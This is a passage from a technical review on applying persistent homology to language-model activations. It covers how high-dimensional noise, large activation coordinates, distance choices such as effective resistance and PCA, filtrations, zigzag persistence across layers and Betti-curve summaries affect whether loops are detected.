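The bottleneck distance between the true and noisy H1 diagrams also stays bounded, but the loop can still disappear completely. For a circle of radius 1, an empty diagram is only 0.87 away from the true one, which is half the persistence of the circle's single bar. Hiraoka and colleagues add a second measure that does not allow matching to the diagonal and grows without limit if the original data had any feature in that homology dimension.

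The Čech filtration fills in a group of points only when the balls around all of them share a common point, whereas the Vietoris–Rips filtration requires only that every two balls meet. For three points at mutual distance L, the sides appear at scale L, but the three balls first share a point at scale 2L/√3, about 1.15L. Between these scales, the sides form an unfilled loop. With n equidistant points, this interval has all the segments but no filled triangles, which gives (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops, or 498,501 for 1,000 points.

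Since L grows as √d, so does the length of these false bars, which is about 0.22s√d in the limit. The noiseless unit circle has a bar of length 2 in this filtration, because its hole closes only when the balls reach the centre. At s = 0.25, the false bars reach that length in about 1,340 dimensions, and an analyst who judged them by length alone would mistake them for strong features. However, their ratio of death to birth stays near 1.15 whatever the number of dimensions.

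To illustrate the Vietoris–Rips result, Hiraoka and colleagues sampled 500 points from a filled square with side 2 and added noise with variance 0.00001 (s of about 0.003) in 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 dimensions. This noise puts two nearly coincident points about 0.14 apart in 1,000 dimensions and 0.45 apart in 10,000. The average spacing of the points is only about 0.09, so even this noise shifts the small loops between them to different scales. A filled square has no true loop, so the experiment shows only that the diagram drifts. The evidence that noise can make a real feature disappear comes from the theorems and Damrich's circle.

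The theorems assume fewer points than dimensions. Many analyses of activations use more points than dimensions, but a larger sample may not solve the problem. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, consider n independent random vectors with mean 0 and rapidly decaying tails. They prove that all pairs become nearly perpendicular, and all lengths nearly equal, once the effective number of dimensions is much larger than ln n. For a million points, ln n is only about 14. The noise turns a curve into a cloud with as many dimensions as the layer has coordinates, and no feasible sample is dense enough to cover such a cloud.

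### Why the stability theorem does not prevent this

*Persistent Homology* (2025), an introduction with applications in biology, calls the method "very strong in dealing with noisy data" and attributes this to the stability theorem. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) also cites stability under noise as a reason for the method's popularity, but notes that single outliers can change Betti numbers considerably.

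The theorem and the results of Hiraoka and colleagues are both correct. The theorem's bound depends on how far whole points move, and noise of size s in each of d coordinates moves a point by about s√d. For s = 0.01, this is about 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.64 in 4,096. In the second case, the bound allows a bottleneck distance of up to 1.28. The theorem guarantees that the unit circle's loop survives only while the Hausdorff distance is below 0.43, a quarter of the loop's persistence. The guarantee therefore fails in a layer 4,096 numbers wide when the noise in each coordinate is one per cent of the radius.

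In this example the loop would probably survive anyway. The noise adds 0.82 to each squared distance, so typical distances run from about 0.9 to 2.2. The total noise variance, s²d, is 0.41, about a fifth of the level at which Damrich and colleagues could no longer detect the circle. The guarantee stops applying at a noise level well below the one at which the method fails. Between those two levels an analyst has no theorem to rely on and has to test whether a loop of the expected size would still be visible.

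### What counts as noise in a network

A network without random components gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so there is no measurement error apart from rounding. Noise here means variation unrelated to the feature being studied, so what counts as noise depends on the feature. If the activations for prompts about different times of day form a ring, they will also vary with the prompt's topic, wording and length, and this variation is noise for a researcher studying the ring.

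Specialists have begun to treat activations as a separate problem. In the announcement for a talk, *Persistent Homology in High Dimensions*, McInnes asks how well the method performs on embeddings and network activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The announcement of a later talk, McInnes (2026), *Persistent Homology for High Dimensional Data and Dimension Reduction*, describes standard Vietoris–Rips constructions as insufficient for such data. Neither announcement contains measurements, so they leave unclear how far the results on artificial noise apply to activations.

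One difference is that irrelevant variation is usually far from equal in all directions. If Σ is its covariance matrix, the expected addition to a squared distance is 2 tr(Σ), twice the total variance. How evenly the noise affects different pairs depends on the quantity that Sansford and colleagues use as the effective number of dimensions,

$$p_{\mathrm{int}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert},$$

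the total variance divided by the largest variance in any single direction. For equal noise in 4,096 coordinates, this is 4,096. If one direction holds half of the total variance, it is 2, however wide the layer is.

With such a low value, distances do not concentrate, and the theorems of Hiraoka and colleagues do not apply. The effect on the ring depends on the dominant direction. If that direction lies in the plane of the ring, points move into the hole and fill it, as in the two-dimensional experiment. If it is perpendicular to the plane, the ring stretches into a band like the side of a tin can, which still has a loop if the sample is dense enough.

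The other difference is that the coordinates a wider layer adds contain only noise in the model of Hiraoka and colleagues, while Sansford and colleagues assume that every coordinate responds to the hidden variable in its own way. For example, each neuron might follow a different random curve as the hour changes. The squared distances produced by the hour then grow with the number of neurons, just as the noise does. As neurons are added, the squared distance between two activations, divided by the number of neurons, approaches its noiseless value plus a constant 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance per neuron. This is the harmless case of a constant addition, in which the loop's bar shortens but remains the only long one.

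Their bound for the persistence diagram has two parts. The first comes from chance differences between the neurons' curves and disappears when p_int is much larger than ln n, where p_int is now computed from the covariance of these curves instead of the noise. The second depends only on σ and remains however many neurons there are. In their example, 1,000 points around a closed curve become recognisable as the number of coordinates rises from 3 to 8 to 20. More dimensions help here, but σ² is only 0.02 for a curve of roughly unit size, a hundredth of the total noise at which the circle of Damrich and colleagues disappeared. The proof also requires independent curves for different coordinates and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Neurons in one layer share their inputs, so independence is doubtful for activations.

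The lay summary of *How High is 'High'?* draws the same distinction between features that are mostly noise and those that carry some information about the structure. The review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that topology suits structured high-dimensional data rather than high-dimensional data in general.

The effect of noise on a layer depends heavily on what fraction of its neurons respond to the feature. Suppose that the hours form a ring, scaled to radius 1, and that the hour and noise contribute equally to each neuron's variance. The noise then adds 2 to each squared distance, and typical distances run from 1.4 to 2.4. If only a quarter of the neurons in a layer of the same width respond to the hour, the noise adds 8 relative to the same ring, and typical distances run from 2.8 to 3.5.

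Researchers who know which variable should produce the loop can estimate where their own data fall. They can collect many prompts for each hour, average the activations within each hour, and treat the deviations from these averages as noise. Dividing the total variance of the deviations by the squared radius of the ring of averages gives the equivalent of s²d for the unit circle. A value well below 2 is encouraging, but that limit is for equal noise in all directions and may not hold for real activations.

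A more direct test is to make an artificial ring with the same radius and number of points, add deviations drawn from the data, and compute its persistence diagram. If the artificial loop does not appear, the absence of a loop in the real diagram is no evidence that the activations lack one.

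## Choosing the distance between activations

Persistent homology can miss a loop that the activations still contain when it uses Euclidean distance, but it also works with other distances. The Vietoris–Rips filtration needs only a table of the distances between every pair of points, and programs such as Ripser accept this table in place of the points. As Athreya and Rosen point out, the table determines everything that persistent homology computes. Different distances can therefore produce different loops from the same activations, so choosing a distance means assuming which differences between activations matter.

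Squaring every distance between activations preserves their order, so the same loops appear, with their births and deaths squared. However, a threshold chosen for the original distances can select different loops after squaring. For example, a loop whose death is 1.12 times its birth fails a rule that requires a ratio of at least 1.25, but passes after squaring because the ratio becomes about 1.254.

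### Large coordinates in raw activations

Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences in all coordinates, so a few coordinates with large differences can dominate it. It also depends on vector length, so two activations that point in the same direction are far apart if one is much longer. Athreya and Rosen describe squared Euclidean distance as the standard baseline in topological studies of networks and consider it appropriate when activation sizes are bounded. Researchers still use it on language models. For example, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) applies it to the last-token activations of 250 prompts per condition.

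Activation coordinates in transformer language models can be extremely large. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. They found "massive" activations in 20 of the models, meaning single coordinates whose size is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest coordinate was 43,008 and the median size in that vector was 5.94. That coordinate would add over 10,000 times as much to the squared length as 4,096 coordinates of median size combined. The largest coordinate was about 700,000 in the largest Gemma 3 model but below 1,000 in all four Qwen3.5 models, so the same analysis can weight coordinates very differently in different models.

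A large coordinate affects Euclidean distance only if it varies between points, because a constant value cancels. The effect therefore depends on which tokens have these large values, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as concentrated at a single token position and nearly constant across inputs. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them in every token's vector in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term only for values at very few tokens, and calls coordinates that are large at many tokens outlier features. It found 10 outlier features in one Llama 2 model and 25 in another, none of them in the coordinates with massive activations.

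If only one token has the extreme value, that token is a distant outlier in a cloud of all the prompt's tokens. It produces one very long H0 bar, which largely determines the mean H0 persistence. A cloud made of the last token of each prompt may avoid this problem. But if every token has a coordinate near 10,000 with a standard deviation of one per cent, that coordinate alone adds 20,000 to the average squared distance, and the amount differs greatly from pair to pair.

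The choice of layer also affects Euclidean diagrams. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss the peak jumps in early or middle layers and then stays high, and this jump alone can change the diagrams between layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations as limited to intermediate layers. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds none in the last layer, but it does find other coordinates with extreme values there, so choosing the last layer does not remove every large coordinate.

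### How one large coordinate hides a loop

Suppose the square with side 1 is centred at the origin, and its corners A, B, C and D are given third coordinates of 100, 100, 110 and 110. The sides AB and CD still have length 1, but BC and DA now have length √101, about 10.05, and the diagonals have length √102, about 10.10. The loop appears at 10.05 and disappears at 10.10, so its persistence falls from 0.41 to 0.05, although the first two coordinates still form the same square.

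| Distance | Birth | Death | Death divided by birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, first two coordinates only | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Euclidean, all three coordinates | 10.05 | 10.10 | 1.005 |
| Cosine | 0.000050 | 0.000091 | 1.82 |
| Cosine, after subtracting the mean activation | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Euclidean, each coordinate divided by its standard deviation | 2.83 | 3.46 | 1.22 |
| Euclidean, first two principal components | 10.05 | 10.10 | 1.005 |
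| Euclidean, first two principal components scaled to equal variance | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. In this example it recovers the loop, because all four vectors share a large coordinate and their directions differ mainly in the other two. A lemma in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows that the cosine similarity of two vectors approaches 1 when both have a very large value in the same coordinate. This makes all the distances tiny, but the loop is still detectable as long as their proportions stay the same. Subtracting the mean activation first, a common step that leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, hides the loop again. Cosine distance also fails when two large coordinates vary independently, because they then determine most of the angle. *All Bark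 and No Bite* (2021) cites earlier work showing that cosine similarity is highly sensitive to such outlier coordinates.

Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance by default. They argue that activations encode meaning mainly in their direction, and that in many dimensions angles remain informative while Euclidean distances become similar. The second argument is doubtful when the noise is independent across coordinates. Such noise makes all vectors nearly equal in length, and for vectors of length 1 the cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. The two distances therefore rank pairs of vectors almost identically, so using cosine distance does little to keep distances informative.

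### Standardising and whitening

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops a large coordinate from dominating the distance, and in the table it restores much of the loop. But it also enlarges coordinates that contain only noise. Suppose two of 50 coordinates form a circle of radius 1 and every coordinate has noise with standard deviation 0.05. The total noise variance is 0.125, far below the value of about 2 at which Damrich and colleagues could no longer detect the circle. After standardising, each of the 48 noise coordinates has variance 1 and the circle's squared radius is about 2. Rescaled to a circle of radius 1, the total noise variance is about 24, so the loop can no longer be detected.

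Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so that the data have the same variance in every direction. Athreya and Rosen offer it as Mahalanobis distance, which they prove is the same as Euclidean distance after whitening. Whitening requires many more points than coordinates. If n points in general position lie in a layer with at least n − 1 coordinates, whitening them with their own covariance makes every pair of points equally far apart. With 250 prompts and a layer with 4,096 coordinates, no loop could appear, whatever the activations. An analyst with so few points has to estimate the covariance from other data or whiten only a few directions.

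### Principal components and normalised PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions removes the noise in all the others. For the unit circle in 50 dimensions with s = 0.25, keeping the two directions of the circle's plane reduces the total noise variance from about 3.1 to about 0.13. But PCA selects directions by variance, so a large irrelevant coordinate comes first. In the square example, keeping one component removes the loop, and keeping two leaves it as short as before.

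Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised PCA, which also gives the retained components equal variance. If X is the data matrix after subtracting the mean, with one row per point, it can be factorised as

$$X = U S V^{\mathsf T},$$

where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is diagonal, with entries that measure the spread along each component. Ordinary PCA uses the first q columns of US as new coordinates. Normalised PCA uses the first q columns of U, possibly multiplied by a constant. In the last row of the table, this restores the square exactly.

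Hiraoka and colleagues set q to what they call the essential dimension, the number of coordinates that contain structure. For standard Gaussian noise and a fixed number of points, they prove that normalised PCA keeps the noisy diagram within a bounded distance of the original as the number of dimensions grows. The bound holds even under their stricter measure of distance, which grows without limit if PCA is left out.

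The proof shows that the diagram after normalised PCA approaches the one obtained by applying the same procedure to noise alone, so the procedure does not recover the original diagram in this case. The bound is also weak evidence. With the columns of U as coordinates, no two points can be more than √2 apart, so births and deaths would stay bounded even if the data had no structure. Normalised PCA can work when the shape's variance stands out from the noise, but the theorem does not show that it finds a shape that noise has overwhelmed.

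The essential dimension is usually unknown, and it can exceed the intrinsic dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs two components, and a ring that bends through activation space may need many more. Damrich and colleagues tested ordinary and normalised PCA on three one-dimensional shapes and found that normalisation did not consistently help. Keeping too few components removed part of the shape, and keeping too many left more noise.

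### Distances on a nearest-neighbour graph

Another approach keeps only the short distances, which are more likely to connect true neighbours. It joins two points if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, then measures distances along the resulting graph. The initial distance still matters because it selects the neighbours. *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025) notes that such a graph is useful only if the observed distances reflect the geometry of the clean data. A massive coordinate that determines which points are neighbours will distort every distance computed from the graph.

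The simplest graph distance is the length of the shortest path, which Naitzat and colleagues used in their study of layers. Stray edges can distort this distance by creating short cuts. On a densely sampled circle of radius 1, the bar for the loop ends at a third of the circumference, or about 2.09. Noise in many dimensions can add an edge across the circle, which splits the loop into two loops of half the length. The single bar then becomes two bars that end at about 1.05, so an analyst looking for one dominant loop would find none.

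Damrich and colleagues recommend two distances based on random walks, in which a walker repeatedly moves along a randomly chosen edge. Let a_ij be 1 if points i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, let g_i be the number of edges at i, and let V be the sum of all g_i. If P^t_il is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at l after t steps, the diffusion distance is

$$d^{\mathrm{diff}}_{ij}(t)=\sqrt{V\sum_l \frac{\left(P^t_{il}-P^t_{jl}\right)^2}{g_l}}.$$

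Two points are close if walkers starting from them have similar chances of ending up at each point after t steps. The analyst has to choose both k and t.

Effective resistance treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor. *SALMAN* (2025), which uses it to study the stability of language models, describes it as the voltage between two points needed to maintain a current of one ampere. It is low when many short routes connect the points. If H_ij is the average number of steps a walker takes from i to reach j for the first time, the effective resistance and its corrected version are

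$$\tilde r_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{V},\qquad r_{ij}=\tilde r_{ij}-\frac{1}{g_i}-\frac{1}{g_j}+\frac{2a_{ij}}{g_i g_j}.$$

Von Luxburg and co-workers introduced the correction. It is needed because in a large graph the uncorrected value approaches 1/g_i + 1/g_j, which depends only on how many edges the two points have and contains almost no information about the shape.

For example, if 1,000 points are spaced evenly around a circle and each is joined to its 50 nearest neighbours on either side, the uncorrected resistance is about 0.020 between neighbours and 0.025 between opposite points. These values are so close that the ring is barely visible. The corrected values are about 0 and 0.005. If a stray edge joins two opposite points, their path distance falls from 10 steps to 1, but their corrected resistance falls by only about 4 per cent, because the edge adds one route to the many that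 already exist.

Damrich and colleagues prove that the corrected resistance combines the squared diffusion distances over all times from one step onwards:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=2}^{\infty} d^{\mathrm{diff}}_{ij}(t/2)^2.$$

The half-steps have no meaning as walks, but the formula extends to them. The correction removes the two shortest times, 0 and 1/2. The user doesn't have to choose a single diffusion time, so k is the only setting. Corrected resistance can violate the triangle inequality, but the Vietoris–Rips filtration doesn't require distances to satisfy that inequality.

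### Distances that use density or a projection

Fermat distance raises each Euclidean distance to a power p and then takes the shortest path through the points. Many short steps then add up to less than one long step, so paths favour dense regions. Distance-to-measure combines the distance between two points with their distances to their nearest neighbours. Isolated points therefore enter the filtration late, which reduces the effect of outliers. Core distance is similar. It makes each pairwise distance at least as large as the distance from either point to its k-th nearest neighbour.

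UMAP and t-SNE draw high-dimensional data in the plane. Both assign weights to the edges of a neighbour graph, then place strongly connected points close together. An analyst can turn the weights into distances or measure distances in the drawing. But a drawing in the plane cannot enclose a void, such as the hollow inside a sphere, and both methods sometimes tear a continuous shape apart.

### The benchmark by Damrich and colleagues

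Damrich and colleagues compared these distances on the noisy circle and on four other shapes prepared in much the same way: two linked circles, a sphere, a torus and a pair of "eyeglasses", which is a circle squeezed almost into a figure eight. For a shape with m known holes, their score becomes

$$s_m=\frac{p_m-p_{m+1}}{p_m},$$

where p_m is the m-th largest persistence. It is near 1 when exactly m bars stand out.

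| Distance | Circle in 50 dimensions | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Score reaches 0 at s of about 0.2 | Matches effective resistance on the torus loops |
| Fermat | No improvement | Better than Euclidean on the eyeglasses and the sphere |
| Distance-to-measure | Score collapses at about 0.15 | Slightly best on the torus loops at low noise |
| Shortest path, core distance, UMAP and t-SNE weights | Modest improvement | The UMAP and t-SNE weights help with the torus void at low noise, but unreliably |
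| UMAP and t-SNE drawings | Very good | Cannot show voids in two dimensions |
| Effective resistance and diffusion | Nearly perfect up to about 0.3 | Best on the linked circles, the eyeglasses and the sphere |

Laplacian eigenmaps, a third method based on the graph's random walks, did equally well on the circle but needs the number of components as an input. In further tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, effective resistance and diffusion distance tolerated more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance before they also failed. This is encouraging for activations, which often have thousands of dimensions.

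The torus was much harder. With 1,000 points, effective resistance was no better than Euclidean distance at finding the two loops, and diffusion distance did poorly because 8 or 64 diffusion steps almost erased the shorter loop, which goes around the tube. With two steps, diffusion distance did as well as the other two. With 5,000 points, all methods improved, and effective resistance and diffusion distance outperformed the rest. A researcher who suspects a torus in activations therefore needs a dense sample and should try short diffusion times, since a long diffusion time can hide the second loop even when a torus is present.

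The score also misses some errors. On the sphere, a score near 0 is supposed to show that a method finds no false loop, but the score is also near 0 when a method finds several false loops of equal length. For example, it did not penalise UMAP in three dimensions, which fragmented the sphere's surface and created many loops.

The benchmark also includes six sets of gene measurements from single cells, all with known cycles. Damrich and colleagues found that two distances based on random walks, effective resistance and diffusion distance, scored higher than competing methods on all six. The malaria data should contain two cycles, one for replication in the blood and one for transmission between mosquitoes and their hosts. Correlation distance, which is cosine distance after subtracting each vector's own mean, failed to identify the two cycles, while both random-walk distances found them with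 scores above 0.9.

But only the malaria data had thousands of dimensions. The other five datasets came already reduced to 10 or 20 dimensions, and four of them used only cell-cycle genes. The five are a realistic test of loop detection but a weak test of resistance to noise in thousands of dimensions.

Damrich and colleagues could recognise the implausible loops in these data because they knew what to expect from the cells. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar layer has no such knowledge. Many different chains of data points, called representative cycles, can also run around the same loop.

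Each method's reported result uses the settings that scored best on that dataset. Choosing them requires knowing the correct answer, so an analyst without it should expect lower scores. This selection does not seem to explain the advantage of the random-walk distances, since effective resistance had only 2 settings to choose from and diffusion distance 4, compared with 24 for distance-to-measure. In a separate test on the one-dimensional shapes, both random-walk distances beat Euclidean distance for most values of k between 4 and 150. Damrich and colleagues have not proved that these distances overcome noise in many dimensions, so the evidence for them is experimental.

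No published study appears to have tested whether effective resistance or diffusion distance improves persistent homology on network activations. Damrich and colleagues mention activations only as a future application. Athreya and Rosen, who wrote later, offer Euclidean, cosine, Mahalanobis, shortest-path and density-adjusted distances, but neither random-walk distance. *SALMAN* applies effective resistance to language models for a different purpose. It would be useful to plant rings of known size among real activations and compare how often persistent homology detects them with each distance.

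### Matching the distance to the claim

Effective resistance is a reasonable first choice for testing whether activations lie on a ring or another shape, if the sample is dense and the graph is connected. PCA is a simpler alternative when a few directions clearly stand out. Neither effective resistance nor normalised PCA gives the size of the loop in the original units. Effective resistance also depends on the number of points. If the ring in the earlier example had 2,000 points and the same k, the corrected resistance between opposite points would roughly double. Comparisons between conditions therefore need equal sample sizes and the same k.

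Many transformers rescale each activation before the next block uses it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that this step turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. For claims about what the next block receives, it is therefore better to apply the model's own rescaling before measuring Euclidean distance. For claims that two conditions differ, raw Euclidean distance is acceptable if differences in activation size are part of the claim. Any standardisation should use the same means and standard deviations for both conditions, because standardising each one separately can remove a real difference or create a false one.

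Researchers can check how much a result depends on these choices by rerunning the analysis with the few largest coordinates removed, with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 principal components, and with several values of k, such as 15, 50 and 100. A report should give the birth, death and representative cycle for every distance tried, and say which distance the researchers chose before seeing the results. If they chose the distance with the clearest loop, they also have to choose the distance with the clearest loop for each null dataset. A ring that passes through the same prompts for every k from 15 to 100 and with 5 to 20 components is good evidence even if it doesn't appear with raw Euclidean distance. A ring that appears only at k = 15 may depend on a few edges of the graph.

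## Choosing the filtration and reading Betti numbers, Betti curves and other summaries

The filtration determines when a group of activations counts as filled in, so different filtrations can produce different loops from the same distances. The analyst then has to reduce a list of perhaps thousands of bars to a few numbers or a curve, and some of these summaries depend mostly on the shortest bars.

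### Ways to fill in a group of points

| Filtration | Three points form a filled triangle when | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Vietoris–Rips | every two of them are within the scale | Distances |
| Čech | equal balls around all three share a common point | Coordinates |
| Alpha | the same holds after cutting each ball back to the region nearest to its centre | Coordinates in few dimensions |
| Witness | every two of them have a third data point close to both | Distances to selected landmarks |
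| Distance-to-measure | their balls overlap, with balls around isolated points starting late | Distances and a number of neighbours |
| k-nearest-neighbour | in every pair, one is among the k nearest neighbours of the other | Order of distances and k |

Bubenik, Hull and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent Homology Detects Curvature*, point out that the Čech complex depends on the space around the points, while the Vietoris–Rips complex depends only on the points. The Čech complex therefore can't be built just from a table of distances, such as corrected effective resistances. It also produces the long false bars that Hiraoka and colleagues found for nearly equidistant points, so it is a poor choice for noisy activations.

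The alpha complex has the same persistence diagram as the Čech complex but usually needs far fewer simplices. *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology* (Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter, 2022) recommends it for points in two or three dimensions, where it is also faster to build than the Vietoris–Rips complex. This advantage disappears in wide layers. In d dimensions, the number of simplices can grow as n to the power d/2 (rounded up), which for 1,000 points is about a million in three dimensions and 10^15 in ten. If the layer has at least n − 1 coordinates and the points are in general position, a single sphere passes through all of them and the alpha complex eventually contains every possible simplex. To use it there, an analyst has to project the activations to a few dimensions first, which may flatten their shape.

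A witness complex saves computation by building simplices only on landmarks, perhaps 100 points selected from 10,000 activations. Two landmarks are connected at scale r if some data point z, the witness, lies within r + m(z) of both, where m(z) is the distance from z to its nearest landmark. A hundred landmarks have only 161,700 possible triangles, and the other 9,900 points still affect which landmarks are connected. But the complex cannot show a loop smaller than the gaps between landmarks. With noise in many dimensions, a point's nearest and furthest landmarks are almost equally far away, so noisy points can connect landmarks on opposite sides of a ring.

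Turkeš and colleagues prefer distance-to-measure filtrations when the data has outliers. These filtrations add points in sparse regions later, on the assumption that those regions matter less. If activations for the hours of the day form a ring but few prompts are about the early morning, the early-morning points enter late and delay the birth of the loop.

Weighting by density is still safer than deleting all points below a density threshold. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner (2015) note in *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations* that such thresholding makes the diagram unstable, because a tiny change in the data can remove a point close to the threshold. They also note that the simplex that creates a feature is unstable, even when the feature's birth and death are stable. They suggest perturbing the input many times and averaging the output. The repeated runs would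 also show whether a loop passes through the same prompts each time.

### Following loops across layers

All of these filtrations except the k-nearest-neighbour one add simplices as a scale grows and describe one layer at a time. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) replace the scale with the layer number. In each layer, they join the last-token activation of each prompt to its k nearest neighbours and fill in every group of up to five points that are all joined to one another. This gives one complex per layer.

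Ordinary persistent homology requires each complex to contain the previous one, but neighbours change between layers, so edges disappear as well as appear. Gardinazzi and colleagues therefore insert the simplices that two consecutive layers have in common:

$$K_1 \supseteq K_1\cap K_2 \subseteq K_2 \supseteq K_2\cap K_3 \subseteq K_3 \supseteq \cdots$$

Zigzag persistence is the version of persistent homology that allows inclusions in both directions. It also produces a list of bars, but each bar runs from one layer to another. A bar from layer 5 to layer 14 means that a loop among the prompts can be followed through every layer in between.

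The intersections make this a strict criterion. Suppose four prompts A, B, C and D form a loop in one layer, and in the next layer a path through a fifth prompt, E, replaces the edge AB. If no other route around the loop exists in both layers, the intersection contains only the open path BCDA. Zigzag persistence then records one loop disappearing and another appearing, even though the prompts may have barely moved.

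The method depends on the order of distances, not their size, so a layer that multiplies all activations by the same factor does not change the result. This helps when layers differ in scale, but not when a coordinate with large values determines which points are neighbours.

In their main experiments, Gardinazzi and colleagues use four 32-layer language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They split 8,000 prompts into 16 subsets of 500 and set k to 4. They summarise the bars with inter-layer persistence, which is based on the fraction of loops in one layer that survive to another. For each layer, they average this fraction over all other layers, weighting each by its distance in layers raised to a power α. A negative α emphasises short-lived loops and a positive α long-lived ones.

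They use these curves and the layers where loops are born to distinguish four phases. Neighbourhoods change rapidly in the early layers, and loops born in the middle layers last longest. Later layers make smaller adjustments, and the last two or three layers rearrange the prompts again.

Part of the middle peak for long-lived loops may come from the weighting, which gives more weight to distant layers. If 80 per cent of loops survived each step everywhere in a 32-layer model, the average at α = 2 would be about 0.09 in the middle but 0.017 at either end. The end values would be lower because the first and last layers are up to 31 steps from other layers, while no layer is more than 16 steps from the middle. Dividing by the total weight does not remove this effect. The weighting does not explain the results for short-lived loops, whose inter-layer persistence rises with depth, levels off in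 the second half and drops at the end.

The number of loops is also weak evidence about shape. With k = 4, the nearest-neighbour graph of 500 prompts has between 1,000 and 2,000 edges. If the graph is connected, it has between 501 and 1,501 independent cycles before any triangles are filled, wherever the points lie. Gardinazzi and colleagues accordingly interpret the bars as a measure of how quickly the prompts' relative positions change. A simple baseline for that claim would be the fraction of each prompt's four nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next.

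They computed diagrams for every k from 1 to 15 and chose k = 4 because it gave the most holes. They say the results are similar for other settings, but their main curves all use k = 4. To check the graph itself, they remove edges below a certain length, instead of varying k, until the graph has 400 to 600 components. The inter-layer persistence curve keeps roughly the same shape. Subsets of 100 to 1,000 prompts also give curves within one standard deviation of each other. Three larger models and most datasets show similar patterns, although code differs in the middle layers. These checks are useful, but plotting inter-layer persistence for several values of k would test the main parameter directly.

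Gardinazzi and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each prompt, which removes the meaning but keeps the words. The births of short-lived loops hardly changed, while inter-layer persistence fell in the second half of the model. The later part of the curve therefore depends partly on coherent text, but the rapid early rearrangement probably does not.

The zigzag method can also be used to choose which layers to remove from a model, by selecting those whose inter-layer persistence is within 10 per cent of the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral scores 53.2 per cent after this removal, compared with 38.2 per cent when two existing similarity measures choose the layers. For Llama 2, the existing measures do better, with 44.0 per cent against 37.4, and for Llama 3 all the methods choose the same layers. In Mistral, the zigzag method removes layers 20 to 29 and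 the others remove layers 19 to 28. The whole difference in Mistral's score therefore comes from a shift of one layer, so the benchmark is weak evidence that tracking loops finds the right layers.

A smaller example uses 12 prompts that ask which month comes four months after a given one. With k = 2, the activations of the month tokens in Mistral have a loop from layer 5 to layer 14, and those of the final token have one from layer 21 to layer 32. Every point in such a graph has at least two edges, so every component contains a cycle, which counts as a loop unless triangles fill it. A loop that lasts for many layers is therefore better evidence for a ring of months than a loop in a single layer, and the evidence would be stronger still if the months appeared along the loop in calendar order.

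### Betti numbers at one scale

In an ordinary filtration, the Betti number at a single scale can change abruptly when the scale moves slightly. Suppose the H1 barcode has one long bar from 0.50 to 1.60 and four short ones, from 0.90 to 1.00, 0.94 to 1.04, 0.97 to 1.03 and 0.98 to 1.02. The number of loops is then 3 at scale 0.95, 5 at 0.99 and 1 at 1.05.

| Scale | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.035 | 1.05 |
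|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

An analyst would report five loops at 0.99 but one at 1.05. Enlarging the data can also change the count, as with the square in the first section. If a layer enlarged every distance by 12.5 per cent, the count at 0.99 would fall from five to one.

A paper that reports a Betti number should therefore also give the scale, how that scale was chosen, and the range of scales over which the number stays the same. In this example, reporting that the count is 1 from 0.50 to 0.90 and again from 1.04 to 1.60 is much more informative than reporting that it is 5 at 0.99.

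### Betti curves

A Betti curve plots the count at every scale, so there is no need to choose one. Software usually evaluates the curve on a grid, counting the bars that contain each grid value. Johnson and Jung (2021), in *Instability of the Betti Sequence for Persistent Homology*, point out that this misses any bar that lies entirely between two grid values. A coarse grid can also miss a peak. In the example, a grid at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 gives counts of 1, 2, 4 and 1, which omits the maximum of 5.

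Johnson and Jung propose counting every bar that exists anywhere in each grid interval. This catches short bars, but they prove that individual entries are still unstable. If a bar's endpoint moves from just before a grid boundary to just past it, one entry changes by 1, however small the move. Smoothing each point of the persistence diagram with a Gaussian removes the jump, but they leave open how wide the Gaussian should be.

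Removing the four short bars from the example barcode moves the diagram a bottleneck distance of only 0.05, half the length of the longest bars removed, but lowers the Betti curve at 0.99 from 5 to 1. Removing 1,000 short bars around the same scale could lower the curve by 1,000 with the same bottleneck distance.

The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ uses the same kind of matching but adds up the costs of all the pairs. It gives a bound on the area between two Betti curves:

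$$\int_0^\infty |\beta_X(r)-\beta_Y(r)|\,dr \le 2\,W_1(D_X,D_Y),$$

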